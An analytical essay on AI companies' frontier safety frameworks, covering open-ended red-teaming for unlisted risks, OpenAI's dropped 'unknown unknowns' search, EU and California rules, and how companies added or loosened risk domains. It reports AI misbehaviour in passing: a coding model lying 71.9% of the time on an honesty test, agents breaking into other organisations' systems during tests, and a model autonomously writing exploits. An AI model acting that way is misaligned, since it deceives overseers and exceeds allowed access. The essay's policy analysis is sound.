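Campos and colleagues, whose scheme SaferAI used as its benchmark, want companies to look for unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search a model for capabilities that might cause serious harm without being assigned a topic.

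The company has to decide who will search for new risks, with what expertise, time and access to the model, and by which techniques. These choices limit what the searchers can find. A team of biologists and hackers will mostly notice new dangers in biology and hacking. Testers who see only the finished product may miss an ability that the model's refusals hide, and testers with only two days will miss anything that takes longer to find. Employees know the model best, but outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions about what matters, so a good search would probably use both.

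Testing the model is only one way to look for unlisted risks. Stelling and colleagues would accept a range of processes, from a literature review to something more structured. Developers can start from existing work, including their own. Stelling and colleagues cite published methods, including those in Anthropic's 2022 work on open-ended red-teaming and a 2023 paper by Koessler and Schuett. They also note that Campos and colleagues saw the model card for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation for exploring hazards in a structured way.

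A finding is of little use until it reaches the people who decide on thresholds and safeguards. Suppose testers with no assigned topic discover that a model is unusually good at tricking patients into missing medical treatment. The company's risk modellers would set out the steps from that ability to widespread harm, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and check whether the discovery changes any of their existing scenarios. If the risk were serious enough, the company would choose a measurable sign of it, such as a score on a new test, and decide which score requires safeguards. If nobody is responsible for this work, the discovery may stay in the testers' notes.

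### What SaferAI found

SaferAI assesses the search for new risks in two places, once under risk identification and again under the monitoring of models after release.

| What SaferAI looked for | Part of the assessment | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red-teaming for unknown risks | Risk identification | 0% for eight companies, 10% for four |
| Use of red-teaming findings in risk models | Risk identification | 10% or less for all twelve |
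| An internal process for identifying new risk domains | Monitoring after release | 50% for Meta, 10% or less for nine companies |
| A way to add new risks to the risk models | Monitoring after release | 75% for Meta, 10% or less for nine companies |

The 10% scores for open-ended red-teaming are based on little more than hints. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no company that clearly intended to discover categories of risk nobody had identified. xAI monitors how people use its models after release, but apparently only for the kinds of risk its framework already covers.

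These results barely affect the overall ranking, because a company that went from 0% to 100% for open-ended red-teaming would gain only five points. It would also have no good example to copy among its competitors' current frameworks.

Meta did better after release because it describes periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops that could add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. It also promises to design new tests for any new threat scenarios or catastrophic outcomes it finds this way. SaferAI withheld higher marks because Meta doesn't say how often it will hold the exercises and warns that their "exact format may vary".

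Meta's process still starts late. According to Stelling and colleagues, it applies only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. If a model can perform four of the five steps in a fraud, a criminal who can manage the fifth already has a dangerous tool, but the model has not met Meta's condition. The condition also refers to a scenario, so a model cannot meet it until someone has imagined the danger. Monitoring after release can reveal a problem only once people have the model. That delay is tolerable for a scam that Meta can detect and block, but much less so for help with a new kind of weapon.

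Meta's scores are also hard to reconcile with SaferAI's summary, which states that companies lack processes for identifying new risks and offer no alternatives. Meta's workshops are such a process, though a vague one. SaferAI probably gave them no weight under risk identification because that criterion is about red-teaming, and a workshop can take place without anyone testing a model. It would be more accurate to say that no company promises open-ended testing before release, though Meta does promise to keep considering which risks it may have missed.

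SaferAI also recorded two other possible sources of early warnings, but it listed them under risk culture. Nvidia interviews its engineering teams to learn about "early warning signs of risks", and xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Engineers who use a model every day could easily be the first to notice something strange. Neither company commits to adding a new risk domain in response to what staff report, but SaferAI could reasonably have given these practices a little credit as ways of looking for new risks.

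### What other companies write

Google DeepMind comes closer to the language of risk management, saying in the announcement of its September 2025 revision that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". SaferAI updated some of its scores for that revision but still gave the company no more than 10% for finding unknown risks, so the phrase evidently didn't come with a commitment to look for new risk domains.

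In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic instead promised to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models for any model that needed comprehensive testing. That gives outsiders grounds to ask what the company considered and rejected. But Anthropic could have made such a case about weapons and automated AI research without looking for other risks.

OpenAI uses red-teaming and bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws, but for purposes other than finding unlisted risks. Its April 2025 framework lists public jailbreak bounties among the possible ways to check whether OpenAI's safeguards work. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, so someone who discovers that the model is dangerously good at something OpenAI never told it to refuse hasn't found a jailbreak and might not qualify for a reward. The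 framework also mentions bug bounties, but for security research. OpenAI promises in the framework to red-team for "unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats", but this refers to weaknesses in its corporate, research and product systems.

### OpenAI's promise to seek "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI had promised more in its first framework, published in December 2023. It made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five elements and conceded that its list of four tracked categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It said it would "continually run a process" to identify and analyse still unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, repeated the promise in a statement hosted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website.

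OpenAI assigned Madry's team to watch for unknown risks and argue for adding them to the framework. The team would send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, and could use it to propose a new category. SaferAI found that later frameworks lacked such a route for turning a discovery into a tracked risk.

OpenAI wrote less about how it would search for new risks. It planned to follow relevant research and monitor misuse, but it didn't promise to let testers explore a model without an assigned topic. Its sample scorecard listed unknown unknowns as "low" risk both before and after safeguards. The ratings were only illustrative, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify a low rating for a risk nobody had identified.

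The best-documented product of this work is a public contest that OpenAI launched before it published the framework. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of the ten best entries describing unusual but plausible dangers. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of possible damage. Dangers proposed in the winning entries included using AI to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, keep people from getting medical care, interfere with patients' doses of medicine, or cause plane crashes by disrupting radio communications.

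OpenAI said the contest had helped it "surface new types of risk" and improve its testing. This is some evidence that an open-ended search can find dangers a company hasn't listed, since none of the four tracked categories was about finance or medicine. The evidence is indirect, because the contest mostly collected ideas about what people might do with AI, whereas open-ended testing examines what a particular model can do. It is hard to find a public case in which testers explored a model with no assigned topic and the developer then added a new domain to its framework.

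About 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion, including online radicalisation and political influence. OpenAI already tracked persuasion at the time, so most of the entries supported its existing list. The entries may have repeated what people were worried about in 2023, which is a weakness of asking the public. Still, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and it didn't create a separate category for any of the winners' less familiar ideas.

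In the same revision, version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI dropped its promise to search for unknown unknowns. It did not list the removal among the twelve items in its change log. It did report there that it would give less priority to safety drills, so it was willing to disclose some of the commitments it was reducing. Stelling and colleagues cite the lost workstream as proof that the gap in today's frameworks "has not always existed".

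Some of the work may have continued under another name. OpenAI now describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. It reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. It can also place a new risk in its Research Categories before anyone can measure it well, which the first framework did not allow. But OpenAI no longer assigns a named team to search for unlisted risks or promises monthly reports on what that team finds, so outsiders now have a much harder time checking whether anyone there is still looking than they did in 2024.

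### What the EU and California require

The EU's code of practice formally commits signatories to the search. They must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also follow a structured process to list other systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company considers information from outside the model as well as the model's own capabilities, and analyses the nature and sources of each risk.

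According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories looking for risks draw on categories that include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. These categories are much wider than the domains in most frameworks, so a company that follows them conscientiously should at least consider discrimination or the effects of AI on elections, even if it concludes that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk there.

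The Code also makes open-ended testing part of model evaluation. METR (2025) shows how a company might write this into its own policy. In a sample framework based on the Code, METR includes open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties" alongside standards for validity and reproducibility. Another sample has a section on exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming, which ends with a part on integrating the findings. A developer trying to meet SaferAI's criteria could start with these drafts.

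CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's process as a cycle that a developer repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. The cycle therefore does not cover risks that the developer fails to identify.

Regulators may find it hard to tell when a search for unlisted risks is poor. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often expects signatories to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A regulator can compare companies' biology tests, but the published frameworks contain almost nothing to compare for open-ended searches. The exception doesn't help either, because no method can conclusively rule out a risk that nobody has described.

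California's SB 53 demands less. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, but leaves them largely free to choose how they look for those risks. The law's fines may even discourage developers from promising to search, since a developer that makes no such promise can't be fined for breaking it.

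OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is the clearest evidence from 2026 of how a developer responded to both sets of rules. In it, OpenAI says that it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify systemic risks. It doesn't describe each process, but its sources for assessing risk include literature reviews, market analyses, outside experts, and what it learns from models already in use. Its final list contains only the four categories that the Code makes compulsory.

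Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published account whether the company searched thoroughly and ended up with only the compulsory list, or started from that list and added nothing. OpenAI mentions expert red-teaming as a way to check whether a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't mention open-ended testing. It also limits its definition to "foreseeable and material" risks, which is reasonable as a legal standard, but a company that never looks for new dangers will foresee fewer of them.

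The document is only a public summary for EU purposes, so the full framework may describe a better search. In it, OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. If the company had followed that rule in April 2025, it would have had to explain why it dropped the search for unknown unknowns.

### How much searching is reasonable?

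Developers have sensible reasons to be wary of this demand, because a search for unknown risks has no natural end. A company can finish a list of tests for whether its model helps people make known biological weapons, but it can always look longer for risks it hasn't thought of.

Setting a budget would solve most of the difficulty of searching for risks when the search has no clear end. Accountants and security testers also stop before they have checked everything, and few people think their work is pointless as a result. A developer could commit a certain number of testers and days to each major model, and repeat the search when the model gains new tools or abilities. It could then report how thoroughly it had searched, although it still couldn't rule out unlisted risks.

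It is also hard to tell a good search from a careless one. If testers report nothing new, the model may have no unlisted dangers, or the testers may have missed them. SaferAI's scores can't show which is true, because they cover only written commitments. A developer could score 90% for a detailed written procedure and then assign the search to two people who have no time to do it.

An auditor with access to internal records could do better by checking who took part, how long they had, which version of the model they used, and why they dismissed certain ideas. The company could also plant an odd behaviour in a copy of the model and see whether testers who hadn't been told about it found it. A failure to find it would be informative, but success would be only mildly reassuring, since a planted problem may be easier to notice than a real one. These checks are imperfect, but safeguards against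 misuse are also difficult to audit, and reviewers still expect companies to have them.

A more serious objection is that looking for unlisted risks takes experts' time away from dangers they already take seriously. Few people understand both pathogens and language models. OpenAI gave a good reason in 2023 for concentrating on a few abilities. It chose its four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. If most catastrophes would require a model that is very good at hacking, weapons, persuasion or acting on its own, careful tests of those abilities will give warning of many scenarios that nobody has written down.

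But this argument holds only if developers keep the tripwires. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and most of autonomy, which made a search for unlisted risks more necessary, but it dropped the search at the same time. The search need not be expensive. The prizes in OpenAI's contest came to at most $250,000 in credits, and the company also used the contest to recruit staff.

OpenAI has also argued that some dangers appear only when people use a model. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the speaker said the company would never come up with some unknown unknowns by "sitting in the room and thinking deeply". OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, releasing models carefully and learning from what the public does with them. This is surely right about some risks, because millions of users will try things that no red team would think of, and a developer that monitors them well will learn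 a great deal.

Monitoring after release works much less well for harms that nobody can undo. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information but adds that new risks of severe harm may need safeguards before the harm has ever occurred. Some dangers also arise before public release, as they did in 2026 when agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A developer can reasonably leave many kinds of scam to monitoring after release, but it needs to look for harms that could be large and permanent before release, and preferably before its own staff use the model widely.

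## Tracking the risks added and dropped between versions

When OpenAI dropped its promise to search for unknown unknowns, it didn't list the change in its change log, so outsiders could find out only by comparing the old framework with the new one. Few people do this regularly. The comparison is slow because a company can keep the same list of risk domains and still rewrite what it promises to do about each.

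### Who compares the versions

METR keeps the fullest index of frameworks. For each company, it links to the document and gives the date of publication and of the last update, if any. In December 2025, only the entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had a field for updates. METR also moves companies between lists as they publish. An earlier copy of the index still listed Nvidia among the signatories without a framework. In 2026, METR added Anthropic's 3.x versions.

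The index lists new versions but doesn't describe how they differ from the previous ones. Old editions of *Common Elements* are more useful for finding changes, because METR quoted passages that companies later deleted. But the latest edition is from December 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 revisions. METR counts updating among the elements that frameworks share, because companies say they will revise their policies periodically and describe how they will do so, but a procedure for approving a revision doesn't oblige a company to explain it.

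The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' promises, has run two trackers. One, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, assessed whether the original sixteen signatories had kept their promises by February 2025. According to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy, most had "failed to live up to every component", including Mistral, Meta and xAI. This presumably means each company missed at least one component rather than all of them, since Meta had published a framework two weeks earlier.

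The group's other tracker, Watchtower, records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that it was still active in 2026 and describes several of its findings. One concerns Google, which had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Comparing versions of the framework couldn't have caught this, because the dispute was about how Google applied its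 rule.

AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman ran alone and without funding, used to review revisions as they appeared. His reviews were quick and blunt. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called OpenAI's April 2025 framework "clearly better but underspecified", and he titled a later post "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful". In June 2026, Reletter's directory entry for the project's newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, showed no issue since September 2025, so the newsletter had no review of Anthropic's February 2026 revision or Meta's April 2026 revision.

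Only SaferAI has scored successive versions of the frameworks against a fixed set of criteria. Stelling and her co-authors also compared the old and new wording for xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. Their comparison is the most detailed, but it covers only one revision by each company.

### Changes at five companies

The table lists the main changes to the risk domains of five companies, and to the thresholds and promises attached to them.

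| Company | Date and document | Added or named | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, version 1.0 | Misuse; autonomy and replication | First version |
| Anthropic | October 2024, version 2.0 | Threshold for automated AI research; promise to assess cyber operations | Replication threshold became a checkpoint |
| Anthropic | February 2026 onwards, versions 3.x | Threshold for sabotage | Promise to pause alone; still no cyber threshold |
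| OpenAI | December 2023, Beta | CBRN; cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy | First version |
| OpenAI | April 2025, version 2 | AI self-improvement as a separate domain; Research Categories | Persuasion; thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and replication |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, first version | Biology; cyber; autonomy; automated AI research | First version |
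| Google DeepMind | February 2025, version 2.0 | Deceptive alignment; biology widened to CBRN | Autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025, version 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Precision of the CBRN, cyber and AI research thresholds |
| Meta | February 2025, version 1.1 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | First version |
| Meta | April 2026, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Loss of control | No domain |
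| xAI | February 2025, draft | Malicious use; loss of control | First version |
| xAI | August 2025, first full version | No new domain | Promises about outside testing and alerting the authorities |

OpenAI's entry for April 2025 is based on the framework's text. The entries for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and xAI's August version are based on passages that Stelling and colleagues quoted, so they may miss changes that didn't affect SaferAI's scores. The table leaves out the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators.

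Meta is the only company of the five whose second version added a domain without dropping or loosening another. But the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta and three other companies for retreating from pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A longer list of risks is less useful if the company has also given itself more freedom to continue when it finds one of those risks.

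### The effect of moving a category

In April 2025, OpenAI split its model autonomy category into three. It continued to track self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The change affected a second domain ten months later, though at first it appeared to affect only one.

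In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models also capable of long-range autonomy. It said it had no robust way to test for such autonomy.

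Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Their reading fits the cyber entry better, since OpenAI lists the safeguards there unconditionally and mentions long-range autonomy only when describing the danger. But OpenAI could point to the entry for long-range autonomy, where it proposes to require a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High in any tracked category. That might suggest that a model must have long-range autonomy before the safeguards are required. On OpenAI's reading, however, the requirement depends on a result that the company doesn't know how to obtain, so it might never apply.

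OpenAI's commitments have also changed without a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached Critical for cyber and described extra safeguards for the model, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI added that it now trained frontier models without live internet access and had introduced safety cases. These changes are substantial and mostly stricter, but an analyst who followed only the framework would have missed them.

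### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI disclosed that it had removed persuasion in its change log and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the revision. Its main argument was that many of the challenges around AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited contributions of its own, such as its role in C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

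The argument about society is a weak reason for dropping a threshold. Records of where content came from can help expose a faked video, but they do much less against a chatbot that talks someone into a false belief over several conversations. OpenAI also combines the two approaches for other risks. At the Critical level for biology, it promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. It could likewise have kept a threshold for persuasion.

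OpenAI's stronger argument was that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion risks don't fit. It didn't name the criterion they fail, but the wording suggests severity. It is hard to show that a persuasive chatbot could kill thousands of people, or to estimate the financial damage from a manipulated election.

But the definition of severe harm had changed little. OpenAI's first framework, which tracked persuasion, set the same financial threshold and a vaguer one for deaths and injuries. OpenAI must therefore have changed its mind about how much harm persuasion could do or how strictly to apply the definition, and it presented no new evidence about persuasion to explain either change.

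Shyam Krishna, a researcher in AI policy, told Fortune that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He also put the question to o3, one of OpenAI's models. Its response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to restore the persuasion category. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. A better reason to keep the category is Mowshowitz's argument that people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the effects.

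Evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. Google DeepMind's test of how far its model changes people's beliefs suggests that persuasion can be measured. But neither that test nor Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns showed that a model could cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires before it tracks a risk. OpenAI reported no such test for GPT-5.5, so nobody outside the company can compare that model with Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's.

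OpenAI also reduced the information available about risks below its thresholds by removing the "low" and "medium" levels. It explained in its change log that these levels had played no operational part in its work. That may be true inside the company, but outsiders had used the medium level as an early warning, as METR did for biology in 2024.

### Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. It also set a threshold for this risk, so its tests of how far a model changes people's beliefs can now trigger a response. Few companies test for manipulation, so this was a real improvement in coverage.

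In the same revision Google DeepMind made its older thresholds less precise. Stelling and colleagues set passages from the two versions side by side.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Cyber | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
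| Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration from 2020–2024 rates, such as a doubling | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Updating safety cases | The company "will" update them | The company "may" update them if monitoring makes it necessary |
| Competitors | No provision | Marginal risk compared with competitors can help justify a deployment |

Some of these changes may be defensible. Testing whether a model helps someone through a realistic scenario could measure danger better than checking whether it knows a certain kind of protocol. The quality of such a test depends on its scenarios, which outsiders can't judge from the phrase "reference scenarios". The benefit of replacing "2020–2024" with "historical" is less clear. Google DeepMind could have kept the dates and added a second measure if it had found the first one inadequate.

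The clause about competitors could matter more than any of the definitions. If every developer can cite the risk that others have already created, each new model may add little risk while the total risk keeps rising. OpenAI attaches conditions to its similar clause, but Stelling and colleagues report none in Google DeepMind's version.

METR's table of risk domains would show only the addition of manipulation. SaferAI's total for Google DeepMind did not change, so it shows neither that addition nor the vaguer wording.

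### Anthropic's two documents

Since the start of 2026, whether Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks has depended on which document a reviewer reads. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no cyber threshold, but the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published just before California's SB 53 took effect, lists cyber offence among the risks it covers.

Anthropic wrote the second document, a compliance framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53, which it had supported. According to Gallagher, the Responsible Scaling Policy makes detailed commitments that no one can enforce, while the compliance framework is legally binding but much less detailed, defining tiers of risk without binding mitigations for them.

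Reviewers could disagree about whether Anthropic covers cyber without misreading anything, because they may rely on different documents. A reviewer who uses METR's method and reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy could leave cyber out of Anthropic's row, or at most record it as a named risk without a threshold. Someone who reads the compliance framework would include it. SaferAI's coverage score could change too, since SaferAI gives a company credit for naming a main risk. The Frontier Model Forum's claim that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats is also easier to defend if the compliance framework counts.

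A regulator deciding whether to fine Anthropic would start with the compliance framework, because Anthropic published it under SB 53. Someone trying to predict when Anthropic would hold back a model would look for a capability threshold tied to a safeguard. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no such threshold for cyber, and if Gallagher is right about the mitigations, neither does the compliance framework.

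Anthropic's models caused more alarm in cyber that year than in any other domain. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The institute lists Mythos among the systems that companies thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic later released a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

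Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that a company can restrict a model even when no threshold requires it to. But Anthropic therefore made one of its most important safety decisions of 2026 largely at its own discretion. Outsiders have no published level of hacking ability against which to check that decision or a similar one about the next model.

Gallagher sees having two documents as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. Anthropic could reply that a company will promise more in a voluntary policy if a mistake there can't lead to a fine. That defence is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Anthropic hadn't removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy within two months of SB 53 taking effect.

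OpenAI also has two documents that cover different risks. Manipulation appears in its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, but not among the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. A reviewer who counts cyber risk as covered by Anthropic because it appears in Anthropic's compliance document should also count manipulation as covered by OpenAI. The simplest solution is to give each document its own row in the table and state whether it sets a threshold for each risk.

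### xAI's unchanged list

xAI named the same two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control, in its February 2025 draft and in the full version that August. The draft consisted largely of placeholders, and xAI published the full version six months after the Seoul deadline. A comparison of domains would find no change, while a comparison of length and completeness would find an improvement.

Stelling and colleagues found that several promises had become weaker. In February, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, which would not let them test the safeguards. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but changed this to "we may notify".

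The August version did set a clear numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. That limit was generous, but a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

That exception is hard to accept for a limit meant to reduce the risk of losing control. Coding agents often act with less supervision than chatbots and can change software directly, so their dishonesty could do more damage. If xAI thought MASK was a poor test for coding models, it could have written the exception into the framework and named another test. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds effectively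 non-binding.

Counting the domains in each version would reveal OpenAI's removal of persuasion, which the company made openly and explained. It would miss xAI's revision, which kept the same domains but weakened their requirements. Anyone who relied on that count would have judged xAI the more consistent company.

### Telling a justified change from a retreat

Stelling and colleagues concluded that some companies had made their commitments less specific or less firm without a clear justification. They cautioned that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, or discover that an earlier promise was badly designed. Without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a company backing away from its commitments.

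OpenAI's change log was incomplete. Adler, who welcomed the revision overall, complained to his followers that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because, as Fortune reported, it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. The framework's text partly supports him. OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. But OpenAI may still have to reassess a model when it first lets customers fine-tune it.

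Publishing reasons for a change doesn't show that the change is justified. Stelling and colleagues contrast the unexplained revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for which the company published extensive reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the original created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting they had them could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

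Karnofsky's reason is more interesting than Kaplan's because it concerns the quality of the tests. If a strict rule tempts staff to underestimate a model, relaxing the rule might produce more honest results. But letting an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold is another way to reduce that temptation. Kaplan's reason concerns the drawbacks of keeping the promise, which were foreseeable in 2023. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Their prediction fits what Anthropic did, although Anthropic could still be right that pausing alone would achieve little.

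A reader can start by asking whether the company's reason for a change concerns the danger or the company itself. New test results, a better threat model or a failed method are reasons to revise a domain. Competition may be a good reason to change what a company promises, but it doesn't reduce the danger, so the company should say that the remaining risk has gone up.

What replaced the old commitment also matters. Replacing a vague threshold with a precise one is probably an improvement, even if the new threshold is higher. When a company replaces a threshold with research, the reader should look for a date or a result that would bring the threshold back. Moving a risk to another policy is acceptable if that policy specifies when the company must act.

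The timing of a change is weaker evidence, because the leading developers now release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release. Stelling and colleagues think unexplained changes near an important release deserve particular attention, and they are right that a company may be tempted to move a limit its next model would exceed. That suspicion is much stronger if the model would have failed the old rule and passes the new one.

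The table applies these questions to six changes. The final column is a judgement, and other readers may weigh the same evidence differently.

| Change | Reason given | What replaced it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made replication a checkpoint (2024) | The levels first considered would not require stronger safeguards | More testing | Mostly justified, if the testing continues |
| OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to research (2025) | Classified knowledge and physical barriers | Research and trained refusals | Reasonable, though weaker for radiological weapons |
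| OpenAI removed persuasion (2025) | Needs wider solutions; doesn't meet the criteria | Usage rules and misuse investigations, with no capability threshold | An open retreat |
| Google DeepMind dropped its 2020–2024 baseline (2025) | None that SaferAI found | "Historical rates" | A retreat unless the company can explain it |
| xAI weakened its promise of outside testing (2025) | None that SaferAI found | An option to share documents | A retreat |
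| Anthropic dropped its lone pause (2026) | Pressure on testing; competitors | Risk Reports and recommendations for the industry | A retreat, with serious arguments for it |

Anthropic's checkpoint is the best example of a company learning something, because Anthropic narrowed a claim about one ability and kept testing for that ability. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the hardest case to judge. It would have looked much more like a considered decision if OpenAI had published a test showing that its models' persuasive ability was far from dangerous, and named the result that would make it track persuasion again, both of which it could still do.
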